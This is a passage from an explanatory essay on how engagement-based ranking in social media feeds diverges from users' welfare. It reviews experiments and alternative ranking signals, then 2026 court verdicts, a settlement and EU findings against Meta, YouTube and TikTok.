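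### An experiment with lists that respond to clicks

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested with real people part of the feedback between rankings and users. In May and June 2025 they showed 432 Americans lists of ten news articles in random order. The articles in each list covered the same event and were labelled as coming from the left, the centre or the right. Participants clicked on one, then said whether they would like or share it on social media.

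Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to get the click, so the top article had roughly twice the chance of the bottom one. People preferred articles that matched their own politics. People with extreme views would have liked or shared 47% to 50% of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 1,534 people and let the lists change as people used them. In the neutral version, everyone saw the same list, which ranked articles by clicks. In the other version, participants on the left, centre and right saw separate lists, and a like or share counted 100 times as much as a click. The researchers ran three independent lists for each version on each of four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. About 250 people used each one.

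In the personalised version that rewarded engagement, participants' clicks on extreme articles from their own side rose by about 20%, while clicks on centrist articles fell by 15% to 20%. On right-leaning participants' lists, extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 on the neutral list to 3.2, and centrist articles fell from 2.4 to 5.5. Participants in the centre didn't significantly change what they clicked on.

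The average article that people clicked on was more extreme for all four topics, though the difference for climate change wasn't statistically significant. The gap between what the left and the right clicked on also widened for every topic except gender policies. These tests treated clicks on the same list as independent, but each click affects what the next person sees. Grouping the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50 gave the same pattern of significant results. The experiment had only three lists per topic and version, which was too few for a test that compares whole lists.

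The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes and shares together, so it can't separate their effects. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, each made clicks more extreme and more divided, and personalisation had the stronger effect on division. A like or share was worth about 100 clicks, which is a large reward, and smaller rewards had smaller effects in the simulations. Participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers chose topics that people already argue about.

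The experiment measured clicks, not opinions, and each participant made only one choice per topic, so their tastes had little time to change. Instead, the lists changed because people with extreme views liked and shared more, which moved the articles they preferred up the list. More moderate people on the same side were then more likely to click on those articles. A platform's users could therefore end up reading more extreme news even if none of them had become more extreme.

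## Replacing or correcting the engagement signal

In the news-list experiment, extreme articles rose partly because the score counted a like as 100 clicks. A platform can give likes less weight, but it still has to decide how strongly a like, a reply or a click indicates that someone valued a post. It can also optimise for longer-term results, try out more kinds of item, or favour particular content, but each of these remedies relies on a new proxy, which can fail in its own way.

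### Working out what each behaviour is worth

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to learn the worth of each behaviour from data instead of setting weights by hand. They assume that a tweet either has value to the person who receives it or does not, and they estimate the probability that it does from everything the person did. Because they cannot observe value directly, they need one behaviour, called the anchor, whose meaning they can assume. Their anchor is pressing Twitter's "See less often" button, and they assume that nobody does this on a tweet they value.

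Here is how the anchor works, with invented numbers. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications that they open but don't value. Among notifications they reply to, they press it on only 0.2%. That is a tenth of 2%, so about a tenth of the notifications with replies must be unvalued, and a reply indicates value with a probability of 90%. In general,

P(valued | behaviour) = 1 − s/r

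where s is the rate of presses after the behaviour, and r is the rate of presses on opened notifications that people don't value. The method needs only average rates, so even a button that people rarely press can reveal what common behaviours mean. But it assumes that once someone has opened a notification, their chance of pressing the button depends only on whether they valued it.

The rate r can't be calculated directly from the logs, because they don't record which notifications people didn't value. Twitter had sent some notifications at random, so Milli and colleagues assumed that people valued none of these and half of those the algorithm chose. If people open 10% of the random notifications, they presumably open 10% of all unvalued ones. Out of 100,000 notifications the algorithm chose, 50,000 are unvalued and people open 5,000 of them. If they press the button on 100 of those 5,000,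 r is 2%.

The researchers fitted their model to three days of Twitter notifications. The estimated probability that a person valued a tweet was 65% if they clicked on it, 84% if they followed a link, 93% if they replied, and 95% if they looked at the tweet for more than 12 seconds. The model also captured combinations of behaviours that a weighted sum would miss. A long session on Twitter was strong evidence of value (91%) if the person had opened the app from the notification, but not if they had clicked on the notification while already using the app (64%).

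People often open a notification to see what it is before dismissing it, but an earlier version of the model assumed that opening one had no effect on whether they pressed the button. It therefore treated opening as a bad sign and gave very different answers, putting the probability at 32% for a click and 57% for a reply. The researchers noticed the mistake because the results looked wrong. That was sensible, but it means they chose the model partly on the basis of their expectations, so the plausible ordering of behaviours is only weak evidence that the model measures value.

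They deliberately didn't report how ranking by this measure would affect engagement, since a measure of value ought to differ from engagement. They suggest checking the measure against surveys, which would be more informative. They also acknowledge that an algorithm trained to win clicks may get more of them for reasons unrelated to value. The comparison with random notifications would then wrongly count some of those clicks as value.

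"See less often" also detects annoyance better than it detects temptation. Someone who enjoys a quarrel or is watching one more video at midnight has no reason to press it. This may be why replies scored so high, although the paper notes that people sometimes reply out of anger. Anchoring on likes would cause other errors, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

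### Asking people and predicting their answers

Platforms can also ask users what they think of the items they are shown. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants from universities, a research institute and seven major platforms. Five of the seven platforms already surveyed users about individual items. YouTube's valued watchtime is one example of how a platform can use the answers.

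Platforms usually show these surveys to a random sample of people and posts. This is an advantage over likes and replies, which come mostly from a small group of active users. But as at YouTube, people can ignore the surveys, and a model has to predict nearly all of the answers.

One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they accounted for only 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can still be useful because a feed has many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the top 1% of posts by prediction will receive answers averaging 0.53 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for perfect predictions. Some of that gap may be noise in the answers, since a person might rate the same post differently tomorrow. Several platforms also found that a model's accuracy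 varied between users and between subjects, such as cats and politics.

The best-measured results come from Facebook's internal documents. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. That result concerns accuracy, while a 2022 analysis comes closer to measuring quality. Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Adding these predictions to the ranking raised the survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3% and reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%. The signal was useful even though people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

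People can abuse negative feedback by dismissing or reporting posts to hurt an opponent. Some platforms limit the influence of these signals or give users trust scores.

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording. Asking "Does this post make you angry?" gives significantly different results from asking whether it would make other people angry. Workshop participants said it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, partly because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has used a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", which leaves more room to distinguish decent videos from excellent ones.

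A company can also choose survey wording that gives the answers it wants, which makes its own judgement look like that of its users. Cunningham and colleagues note that it could look for an innocuous question to justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

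Several platforms said that predictions from at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment that could help, in which Meta employees and outside researchers are making the Facebook feed respond to volunteers' feedback over several months.

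Survey questions about a whole platform are less useful for ranking because the answers hardly change. In a 2018 test, Facebook's switch to meaningful social interactions raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no effect on general well-being. Facebook's surveys that summer also recorded complaints about feed quality, which suggest a worse effect than these results do. The complaints may have had other causes, but satisfaction with Facebook could also stay steady while some of the posts got worse.

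Settings let users correct the ranking themselves, but at most platforms only a few per cent of users change anything beyond whom they follow. The rest may still be dissatisfied. When Meta made hiding like counts optional, 0.72% of people hid them, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Workshop participants doubted that people who rarely touch a simple setting would type requests in full sentences, as Facebook now asks them to do.

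### Waiting longer before judging a change

A short test can mislead even when it measures the right thing. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos eventually raised watch time, but after three weeks watch time was 0.5% lower. A company that ended the test then would have reversed the demotion.

Facebook found the same reversal by removing several quality scores, including one for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users.

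Both companies made their comparisons using a holdout, a group of users who keep an older version or go without a feature that everyone else gets. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps one group out of all of them. Comparing this group with other users shows the combined effect of many small changes, each of which may have looked harmless in its own test.

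A long test still has to separate the immediate effect of a change from what people have learned from it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, faced this problem when they studied whether people learn to ignore ads on Google's search page. Suppose one group sees three ads per page for three months and another sees two. The first group will probably click on more ads, partly because it sees more. To find out what people have learned, Google then shows both groups two ads. Any remaining difference must come from what they saw before.

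In a hypothetical example, showing users a third ad raises clicks by 20% on the first day. If both groups are later shown two ads and the users who had seen three click 25% less than the others, the long-term effect of the third ad is 1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90, a loss of 10%. A two-week test would have recorded most of the gain but little of the loss.

This method gives a result only when the test ends, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a second experiment in which, each day, a different random set of people sees three ads. These people are used to two ads, so comparing them with the long-term group on the same day shows how much the long-term group has learned so far. Google tracked people through browser cookies, which not everyone keeps for months, but Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results.

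Hohnhold et al. (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, found that people's willingness to click on ads depended on the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. Google reduced the number of ads on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years, and the paper reports that this was good for both users and the business. This is the company's own account, but it is a rare case in which measuring over a longer period led a company to show fewer ads, even though ads earned it money.

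Engagement ranking doesn't always look worse when its effects are measured over a longer period. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was 3% lower after ten days and still falling. In the 2020 experiments, time spent was 20% lower on Facebook and 10% lower on Instagram, on average over three months. Twitter users the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Engagement ranking evidently keeps usage higher for years, though the rankings in these comparisons also included quality scores and other adjustments.

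However, optimising for retention can reward habit, because heavier use now leads to heavier use later, whether or not people wanted it. A company that made its feed more tempting and checked three weeks later who was still coming back could mistake this habit for satisfaction. It could use retention to detect content that drives people away, but not content that people regret yet keep returning to.

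It is also hard to choose ranking weights by their effect on retention. Experiments must be very large and long, so a company can test only a few of the possible combinations. Past data are more plentiful, but people who comment a lot may differ from others in ways that also make them come back. Workshop participants' rule of thumb was that effort matters, so a long comment is better for retention than a short one. But rewarding longer comments also favours arguments, as it did at Facebook after 2018, so a weight that improves retention can still reduce quality.

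### Separating impulse from value by the timing of visits

Return visits might still reveal value if impulse and value bring people back at different times. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta's research laboratory, develops this idea. The title comes from psychology's distinction between quick, impulsive decision-making (System 1) and slow, deliberate decision-making (System 2), which correspond roughly to the two selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

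Each session makes another visit more likely in two ways. The pull of moreish content is strong but fades quickly, while the effect of useful content lasts longer. The rate of visits at any moment is

λ = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway, and the sum is over all past sessions, where s is the time since each one. On average, a session directly triggers α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through value. The two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and the model assumes that impulse fades faster (β₁ > β₂).

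For example, suppose β₁ is 2 per day and β₂ is 0.1 per day, and compare two sessions that each trigger 0.4 further visits. The first works purely through impulse, so it triggers 0.35 visits within a day and practically none after a week. The second works purely through value, so it triggers 0.04 visits within a day and 0.20 after a week. A company that counted next-day visits would prefer the first session, while one that counted only visits after the first week would prefer the second.

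Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, records of people's visits and what they saw are enough to tell the two effects apart. The system can then rank items by value alone. In their simulations, ranking by value gave users much more utility than ranking by engagement. But the simulations used synthetic data, so they don't test whether real people behave as the model assumes.

The assumption that impulse fades quickly is doubtful. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, habit still affected people's use weeks after the payments stopped, and this model would count that effect as value. Agarwal and colleagues state that they don't model long-term addiction. Measuring value by return visits can also undervalue something that solves a problem, since someone who watches a good video about fixing a tap doesn't need to watch another.

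### Trying out less popular items

A click counts the same whether someone finds an item passable or wonderful, so an engagement-based feed gains little from identifying the people who would love something unusual.

In an invented example, an app shows two items per visit, and each person makes 100 visits. When both items are popular, everyone clicks on one of them in 60% of visits, and each click is worth 1 to the person. One person in ten is a fan of a niche subject. If the app replaces one popular item with a niche one, fans click on the niche item in 55% of visits and the popular one in 10%, and each niche click is worth 5 to them. Everyone else ignores the niche item and clicks on the popular one in 50% of visits.

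The app can show everyone this mixture for ten visits, then keep it only for people who have clicked on a niche item. A fan would almost certainly have clicked on one by then.

| Average per person over 100 visits | Two popular items throughout | Mixture for ten visits, then by taste |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| Value | 60.0 | 81.6 |

Trying out the niche items reduces clicks by 0.7% and raises value by 36%. A company that keeps whichever version gets more clicks would reject the change, although it would be much better for users. Clicks fall only slightly because the second popular item added few of them, and because the app goes back to two popular items for most people after ten visits. If people made only ten visits each, the mixture would reduce clicks by 14%.

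The method depends on how common and enthusiastic the fans are. If fewer than about one person in 230 were a fan, the search would lower average value. A real platform also has thousands of niches and can't try each one on every user, so it has to guess a user's interests from those of similar users. X does a small version of this exploration when it lifts one little-seen post to around fifteenth place, which is meant to help new authors as well as viewers.

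Exploration also relies on clicks to identify the fans. In the example, only real fans click on the niche items. If those items had misleading titles, curious people would click on them too, and the app would wrongly classify them as fans. Exploration helps when a platform lacks data on people's tastes, but it doesn't make a click better evidence that an item was worth seeing.

### Favouring particular kinds of content

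A platform can decide what kinds of post to promote instead of looking for a better measure of each person's reaction. Most platforms already give substantial weight to quality scores, which don't depend on who is viewing the post. These scores may measure accuracy, originality or civility, so they can differ from what a reader would find worthwhile.

Many participants in the workshop had found that posts with higher predicted engagement scored lower on quality. This is hard to confirm from the posts that people see. If a feed shows posts that score well on either engagement or quality, the low-engagement posts it shows will mostly be high-quality. Engagement and quality will then look negatively correlated among the posts shown, even if they are unrelated in the full set. The same caution applies to an internal Facebook analysis, which found that people were less likely to call the most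 widely seen posts "good for the world".

Measuring whether different kinds of people engage with a post seems to avoid some of this trouble. In 2020 Facebook found that comments popular with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those popular with a uniform one. X uses a similar principle in Community Notes, where users add corrections to posts. A note does better if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This makes it harder for one faction to push a note up by itself, but ranking posts the same way could bury a useful post that concerns only one group.

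Another option is to let people choose the values a feed should promote. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system in which a language model labels how strongly each post expresses the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues measured. People give each value a positive or negative weight by answering a questionnaire or adjusting controls. The system multiplies the strength of each value in a post by its weight and adds up the results.

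In both experiments, participants saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed and tried to identify the one ranked by their values. They could tell the two apart, but this became harder, up to a point, as they combined more values. Across 188 feeds, the value ranking and X's ranking had an average Kendall's tau of 0.06, which means they put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

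These results show that people can change a feed in a way they recognise, but finding out whether they prefer it would take weeks of use. Someone may value achievement without wanting to read people boasting about their careers. People who write posts could also learn to use the language of caring. The paper discusses the danger of a platform or government imposing its own values on everyone.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge by Stray and colleagues, which altered people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months, is the best evidence on effects over time. Its individual results are more useful than the average for choosing a remedy. Promoting constructive posts alone had no statistically significant effect on polarisation. Promoting them while also demoting insults and outrage reduced the polarisation index by 0.042 standard deviations. Adding reliable news, up to 15% of the feed,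 reduced it by 0.044 but didn't make people better informed on the researchers' test.

People who saw the added news also reported a significantly worse experience of social media, as did those who saw posts that contradicted political stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults did not significantly worsen people's experience, which makes it the most promising of the five. But the difference between it and only promoting constructive posts could be due to chance.

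The average effect of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge on the gap in warmth between the parties is at least similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found on X. In an earlier experiment, people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side moved by about 1 degree on the same scale. Participants in the Challenge became warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

Time spent on X rose slightly on average, but the ranking that favoured political posts likely to appeal to both parties reduced it. Stray and colleagues infer that platforms don't always have to lose engagement to provide a social benefit. This seems right for X, at least on desktop computers, where the average increase was statistically significant, but most people use social media on their phones.

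### Comparing the remedies

| Signal or method | Best evidence | Cost in engagement | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many behaviours, anchored on "See less often" | Plausible ordering of behaviours on Twitter | Deliberately not reported | Misses posts that tempt people without annoying them |
| Predicted survey answers | Views of misinformation down 12% in a Facebook test | No clear public figure | Weak predictions, missing answers and convenient wording |
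| Predicted dislikes | "Worth your time" measure up 3.3% at Facebook | No clear public figure | People may dismiss posts to hurt an opponent |
| Quality scores, judged over a long period | Facebook users without some of them less active after two years | About 0.4% of posts seen after a month, later a gain | Scores may not match what each reader values |
| Fewer ads, judged over a long period | Google's mobile ads cut by about half | Good for the business, according to Google staff | Retention and clicks can reward habit |
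| Timing of return visits | Simulations only | Untested on real users | Treats lasting habits as value |
| Trying out niche items | Invented example | 0.7% of clicks in the example | Still uses clicks to identify tastes |
| Declared values | People recognised their own value-ranked feeds | Untested over time | A post can express a value and still be dull |
| Constructive posts and news | Gap in warmth between parties down 1.5 degrees | Slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X | Some versions gave people a worse experience |

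Only two rows, on predicted dislikes and on constructive posts and news, show how a new ranking affected people's own judgement of their experience. The figure for dislikes is more encouraging, but it comes from a company's internal analysis, and both changes were small.

Some of these methods would work well together because their errors differ. Predicted dislikes could identify posts that annoy people immediately, while a long holdout could detect posts that make them leave after a year. Platforms could also optimise less aggressively for any of these signals. A feed that people enjoy, recommend in surveys and return to out of habit would still score well on most of these measures, even if they wished they used it less. To detect that, a platform would need to know what people choose when they aren't looking at the feed, such as the limits they set for the following day.

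## Whether engagement is a mistaken proxy or the company's goal

A platform that knew exactly how much of their time people regretted would still need a reason to act on that knowledge. Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, and people who scroll for longer see more advertisements, so engagement may be a good measure of what the company wants. If so, the problem with feeds is a conflict of interest between the company and its users, and has little to do with Goodhart's law.

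This objection is partly right, because whether a proxy has failed depends on whose goal it was supposed to serve. But companies have described their goals in public. In 2012 YouTube took longer watching as a sign of happier viewers and also expected it to bring in more revenue. Watch time can keep tracking revenue after it has stopped tracking happiness. The failure doesn't require greed either, since even the well-meaning company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model can make its content too moreish.

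### Three gaps

A ranking metric can diverge from the company's profit, profit can diverge from users' welfare, and users' welfare can diverge from public benefit. Users' welfare here means how well off people are by their own considered judgement. The table illustrates each gap with an invented change to a video app.

| Change | Clicks next week | Profit over two years | Users' welfare | Public benefit |
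|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove videos with misleading titles | Down | Up | Up | Up |
| Stop autoplay after an hour | Down | Down | Up | Up |
| Recommend a hateful political show less often to its fans | Down | Down | Down | Up |

A company that cared only about profit would remove the misleading videos once it had measured their effect for long enough, but it would keep autoplay, because more viewing means more advertising. A company devoted to its users would stop autoplay but keep recommending the show, because the fans value it and the harm falls on other people.

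For the company, only the gap between clicks and profit is a case of Goodhart's law. A user has no stake in the company's profit and sees the wrong things in the feed, whichever of the first two gaps is the cause.

Allcott and colleagues found signs of the other two gaps in an earlier experiment. People who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections reported higher well-being. They also valued Facebook less afterwards, which suggests that the usual estimates of its worth to users are too high. The effects on the public were mixed, because they became less politically polarised but knew less about the news. Deactivation removed everything on Facebook, including friends and groups, so the experiment can't show how much the ranking contributed.

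Facebook's groups illustrate how what users want can differ from what benefits the public. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) describes a 2016 internal presentation that reported extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. Facebook's researchers concluded that the company's algorithms were responsible for the groups' growth. Some of the people who joined may have got what they wanted.

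### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a test in which Facebook had to choose between the quality of its feed and the amount of user activity. The company asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". It then trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad, and demoted those posts.

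In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely monitored this number, known internally as sessions. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", the team wrote. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version.

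The company seems to have treated sessions as a constraint on its other aims, much as Zuckerberg had refused earlier that year to accept a material loss of meaningful social interactions. This fits the view that engagement was close to the company's real goal.

It's harder to say which gap the test revealed, because Roose and colleagues don't report how far sessions fell or how long the tests ran. Sessions may have recovered later, since YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos also looked like a mistake after three weeks. If they would have recovered, Facebook misjudged its own interests. If not, its profit conflicted with something else, but not necessarily with users' welfare, because the survey asked about the world rather than the person's own time, and people can enjoy posts that they think do harm.

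Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never changes the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. By that standard, the company could still use time spent to decide close cases.

Facebook accepted an unknown risk to engagement after the November 2020 election, when false claims of fraud were spreading. Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to scores for the quality of publishers' journalism, which made mainstream news outlets more visible and hyperpartisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

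Employees also blamed politics for the limits on some other tools. One tool demoted posts that provoke a flood of hateful comments, and Facebook used it only in groups after its policy team found that wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen denied that political concerns or lost usage had prevented wider use, and said opponents could have sabotaged a page by filling it with toxic comments. If the employees were right, the company was also trying to avoid political trouble, so engagement doesn't fully describe its goal either.

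### Whether satisfied users are worth more

A company can reply that its profit and its users' welfare rarely conflict for long, because people leave products that waste their time. YouTube says that demoting tabloid videos eventually raised watch time, and Google staff say that showing fewer mobile ads was good for the business. Poor content can also harm a company in ways that a count of sessions doesn't measure. A Facebook data scientist called the side effects of the 2018 ranking change "an increasing liability" in a memo reported by The Wall Street Journal (2021).

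These examples probably make the companies look better than they are, because companies have little reason to publish cases where serving users better lost money. In the long-running comparisons with chronological feeds, engagement ranking also kept usage higher for years. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the company loses a user only after most of the harm is done.

Competition should help, since a user with a better alternative quits sooner. But Meta (2026) argues that when teenagers face restrictions on one app, "they simply move to another". In that case, a company that restrains itself when its rivals do not loses revenue without making its users better off. Meta has an interest in binding its rivals to the same rules, but its argument is sound and hard to reconcile with the claim that looking after users pays for itself.

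### Which remedy narrows which gap

Long tests and holdouts narrow the gap between the metric and profit. Quality scores also narrow it when a company keeps them because they raise activity after a year or two. Companies are likely to adopt these remedies voluntarily.

Predicted survey answers, predicted dislikes and behaviours anchored on a "See less often" button come closer to measuring users' welfare. Separating impulse from value by the timing of visits would too, if it worked on real people. These measures could narrow the gap between profit and users' welfare, but only if the company gives them more weight than profit alone would justify. A company that uses survey answers because satisfied viewers come back is only improving its forecast of profit. Outsiders can't tell whether YouTube gives these measures that extra weight or only uses them to forecast profit.

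Recommending niche items to find their fans could narrow either gap, depending on whether those fans eventually bring in more money. Letting people state which values they want in their feeds improves their welfare only to the extent that those values predict what they find worthwhile.

Accuracy ratings, added news and the promotion of constructive posts are meant to narrow the gap between what benefits the public and what users enjoy. Stray and colleagues' experiment showed this gap, as participants who saw more reliable news reported a worse experience of social media.

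Courts and regulators can change what is profitable by making harm expensive or forbidding a feature. This doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, but so far they have focused mostly on how apps keep people scrolling and less on how feeds choose posts.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that using Instagram and YouTube from a young age had become addictive and had contributed to depression, suicidal thoughts and a distorted view of her body. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and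 30% to YouTube. The jurors deliberated for nine days and weren't unanimous. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

Scientific American ties the finding of negligence to infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user reaches the end, and to autoplay. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports that the plaintiff's lawyers also blamed recommendations and notifications. However, the verdict doesn't establish that either company ranked the wrong items highly.

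The legal strategy made such a finding unlikely. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff attacked the apps' design, and the court repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that she ruled that Section 230 doesn't address a company's design choices and found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of content. Meta replied that the case was an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment. KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies were appealing by mid-July.

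Design is harder to separate from content in a ranking than in autoplay, because autoplay starts a video regardless of what it contains, while a ranking's only function is to choose content. If the appeal courts accept Kuhl's distinction between design and content, it will probably protect verdicts about scrolling and notifications better than verdicts about which posts a feed selected.

Six million dollars is trivial for either company. But Legal Reader reports more than 3,300 similar cases in California's courts and another 2,400 in federal court. If every case ended in the same award, which is very unlikely, the total would be about $34 billion.

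### The states' case against Meta

In a trial that opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey argued that keeping children on Facebook and Instagram for longer raised Meta's revenue and harmed the children's mental health, as NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) reports. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this was bad for them. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, accused the states of taking internal studies out of context. He didn't dispute that some teenagers struggle to manage their time on the apps, but said Meta took this seriously and had tried to help.

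The two sides settled after eight days, so the case ended without a verdict. Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The judge approved the agreement the same day, and Meta denied liability.

Most of the terms limit time on the apps and don't change the ranking. Users under 18 are limited to two hours a day and blocked from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta will mute most notifications during school hours and let teenagers turn off autoplay. The main term on ranking lets them choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Meta must offer this choice again every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and may not preselect an answer, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from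 Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

The personalised feed remains the default, which is a serious weakness because few people change settings. Critics quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also object that the agreement leaves infinite scroll in place and relies too heavily on parents.

The lawyers who drafted the time limit expected people to game it. Videos of 22 minutes or longer don't count towards the two hours unless they are compilations of short clips or are padded with silence or a still image.

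PPC Land puts the guaranteed payments at about $12.2 billion. The rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. Spread over ten years, the guaranteed part is about 0.6% a year of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The guaranteed payments don't vary with how much teenagers use the apps, so they give Meta no direct reason to make the apps less engaging. The time limits matter more, because Meta can't sell advertising for time that teenagers aren't allowed to spend on the apps.

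### The European Commission's preliminary findings

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, issued three preliminary findings in 2026 about designs that drive engagement. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer. If the Commission confirms it, the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

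| Date | Platform | What the Commission wants changed in the ranking | Other changes it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | "Adapting" the recommender, without details | Turn off infinite scroll over time; effective screen-time breaks, including at night |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Make it "less engagement-oriented" | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; effective screen-time breaks |
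| 6 November | TikTok | Rely more on explicit preferences and stop using watch time as a signal | Controls that are easier to find and use |

The February and July cases mainly concern features that prolong a session under any ranking, including a chronological one. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission argues that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode". It also accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The July release, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), makes similar points about Meta and adds that users can easily dismiss its time-management tools.

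The November case concerns the ranking itself. According to the Greek text of the announcement in advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του*, when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss or body image, TikTok's system treats this as interest and recommends more of them. Pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the system gives watch time priority over the request.

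The Commission's diagnosis is stronger than one of its proposed remedies, which is to remove watch time from the ranking. TikTok would then depend more on likes, comments and shares, which can favour posts that provoke arguments. Giving users' explicit preferences priority over watch time is more promising, provided that enough users express them.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In November it said the Commission had misrepresented how its platform works and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, replies that the findings are similar to those of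 two Amnesty International studies, which documented how the feed can lead children who watch videos about mental health to depressive and suicidal content.

### The dispute over addiction

The companies also reject the word "addiction". FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the defence questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid and suggested that alleged abuse by the plaintiff's parents had caused her problems. After the verdict, Meta said that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health, and Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

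Both sides can cite research. Scientific American describes some studies in which social media had an addictive effect roughly like that of gambling, and others in which young people who used it in moderation had higher well-being than those who didn't use it at all.

The dispute matters a great deal in a case like K.G.M.'s, where the jury had to decide whether the apps had harmed a particular person, but much less for judging whether engagement overstates what people want. Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" in an economist's sense, as habit combined with a lack of self-control, and they diagnosed nobody. But most participants who could limit their own use did so, which means that some of the time recorded as engagement is time people would have chosen to spend on something else.

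## What recommender systems teach about optimising a proxy

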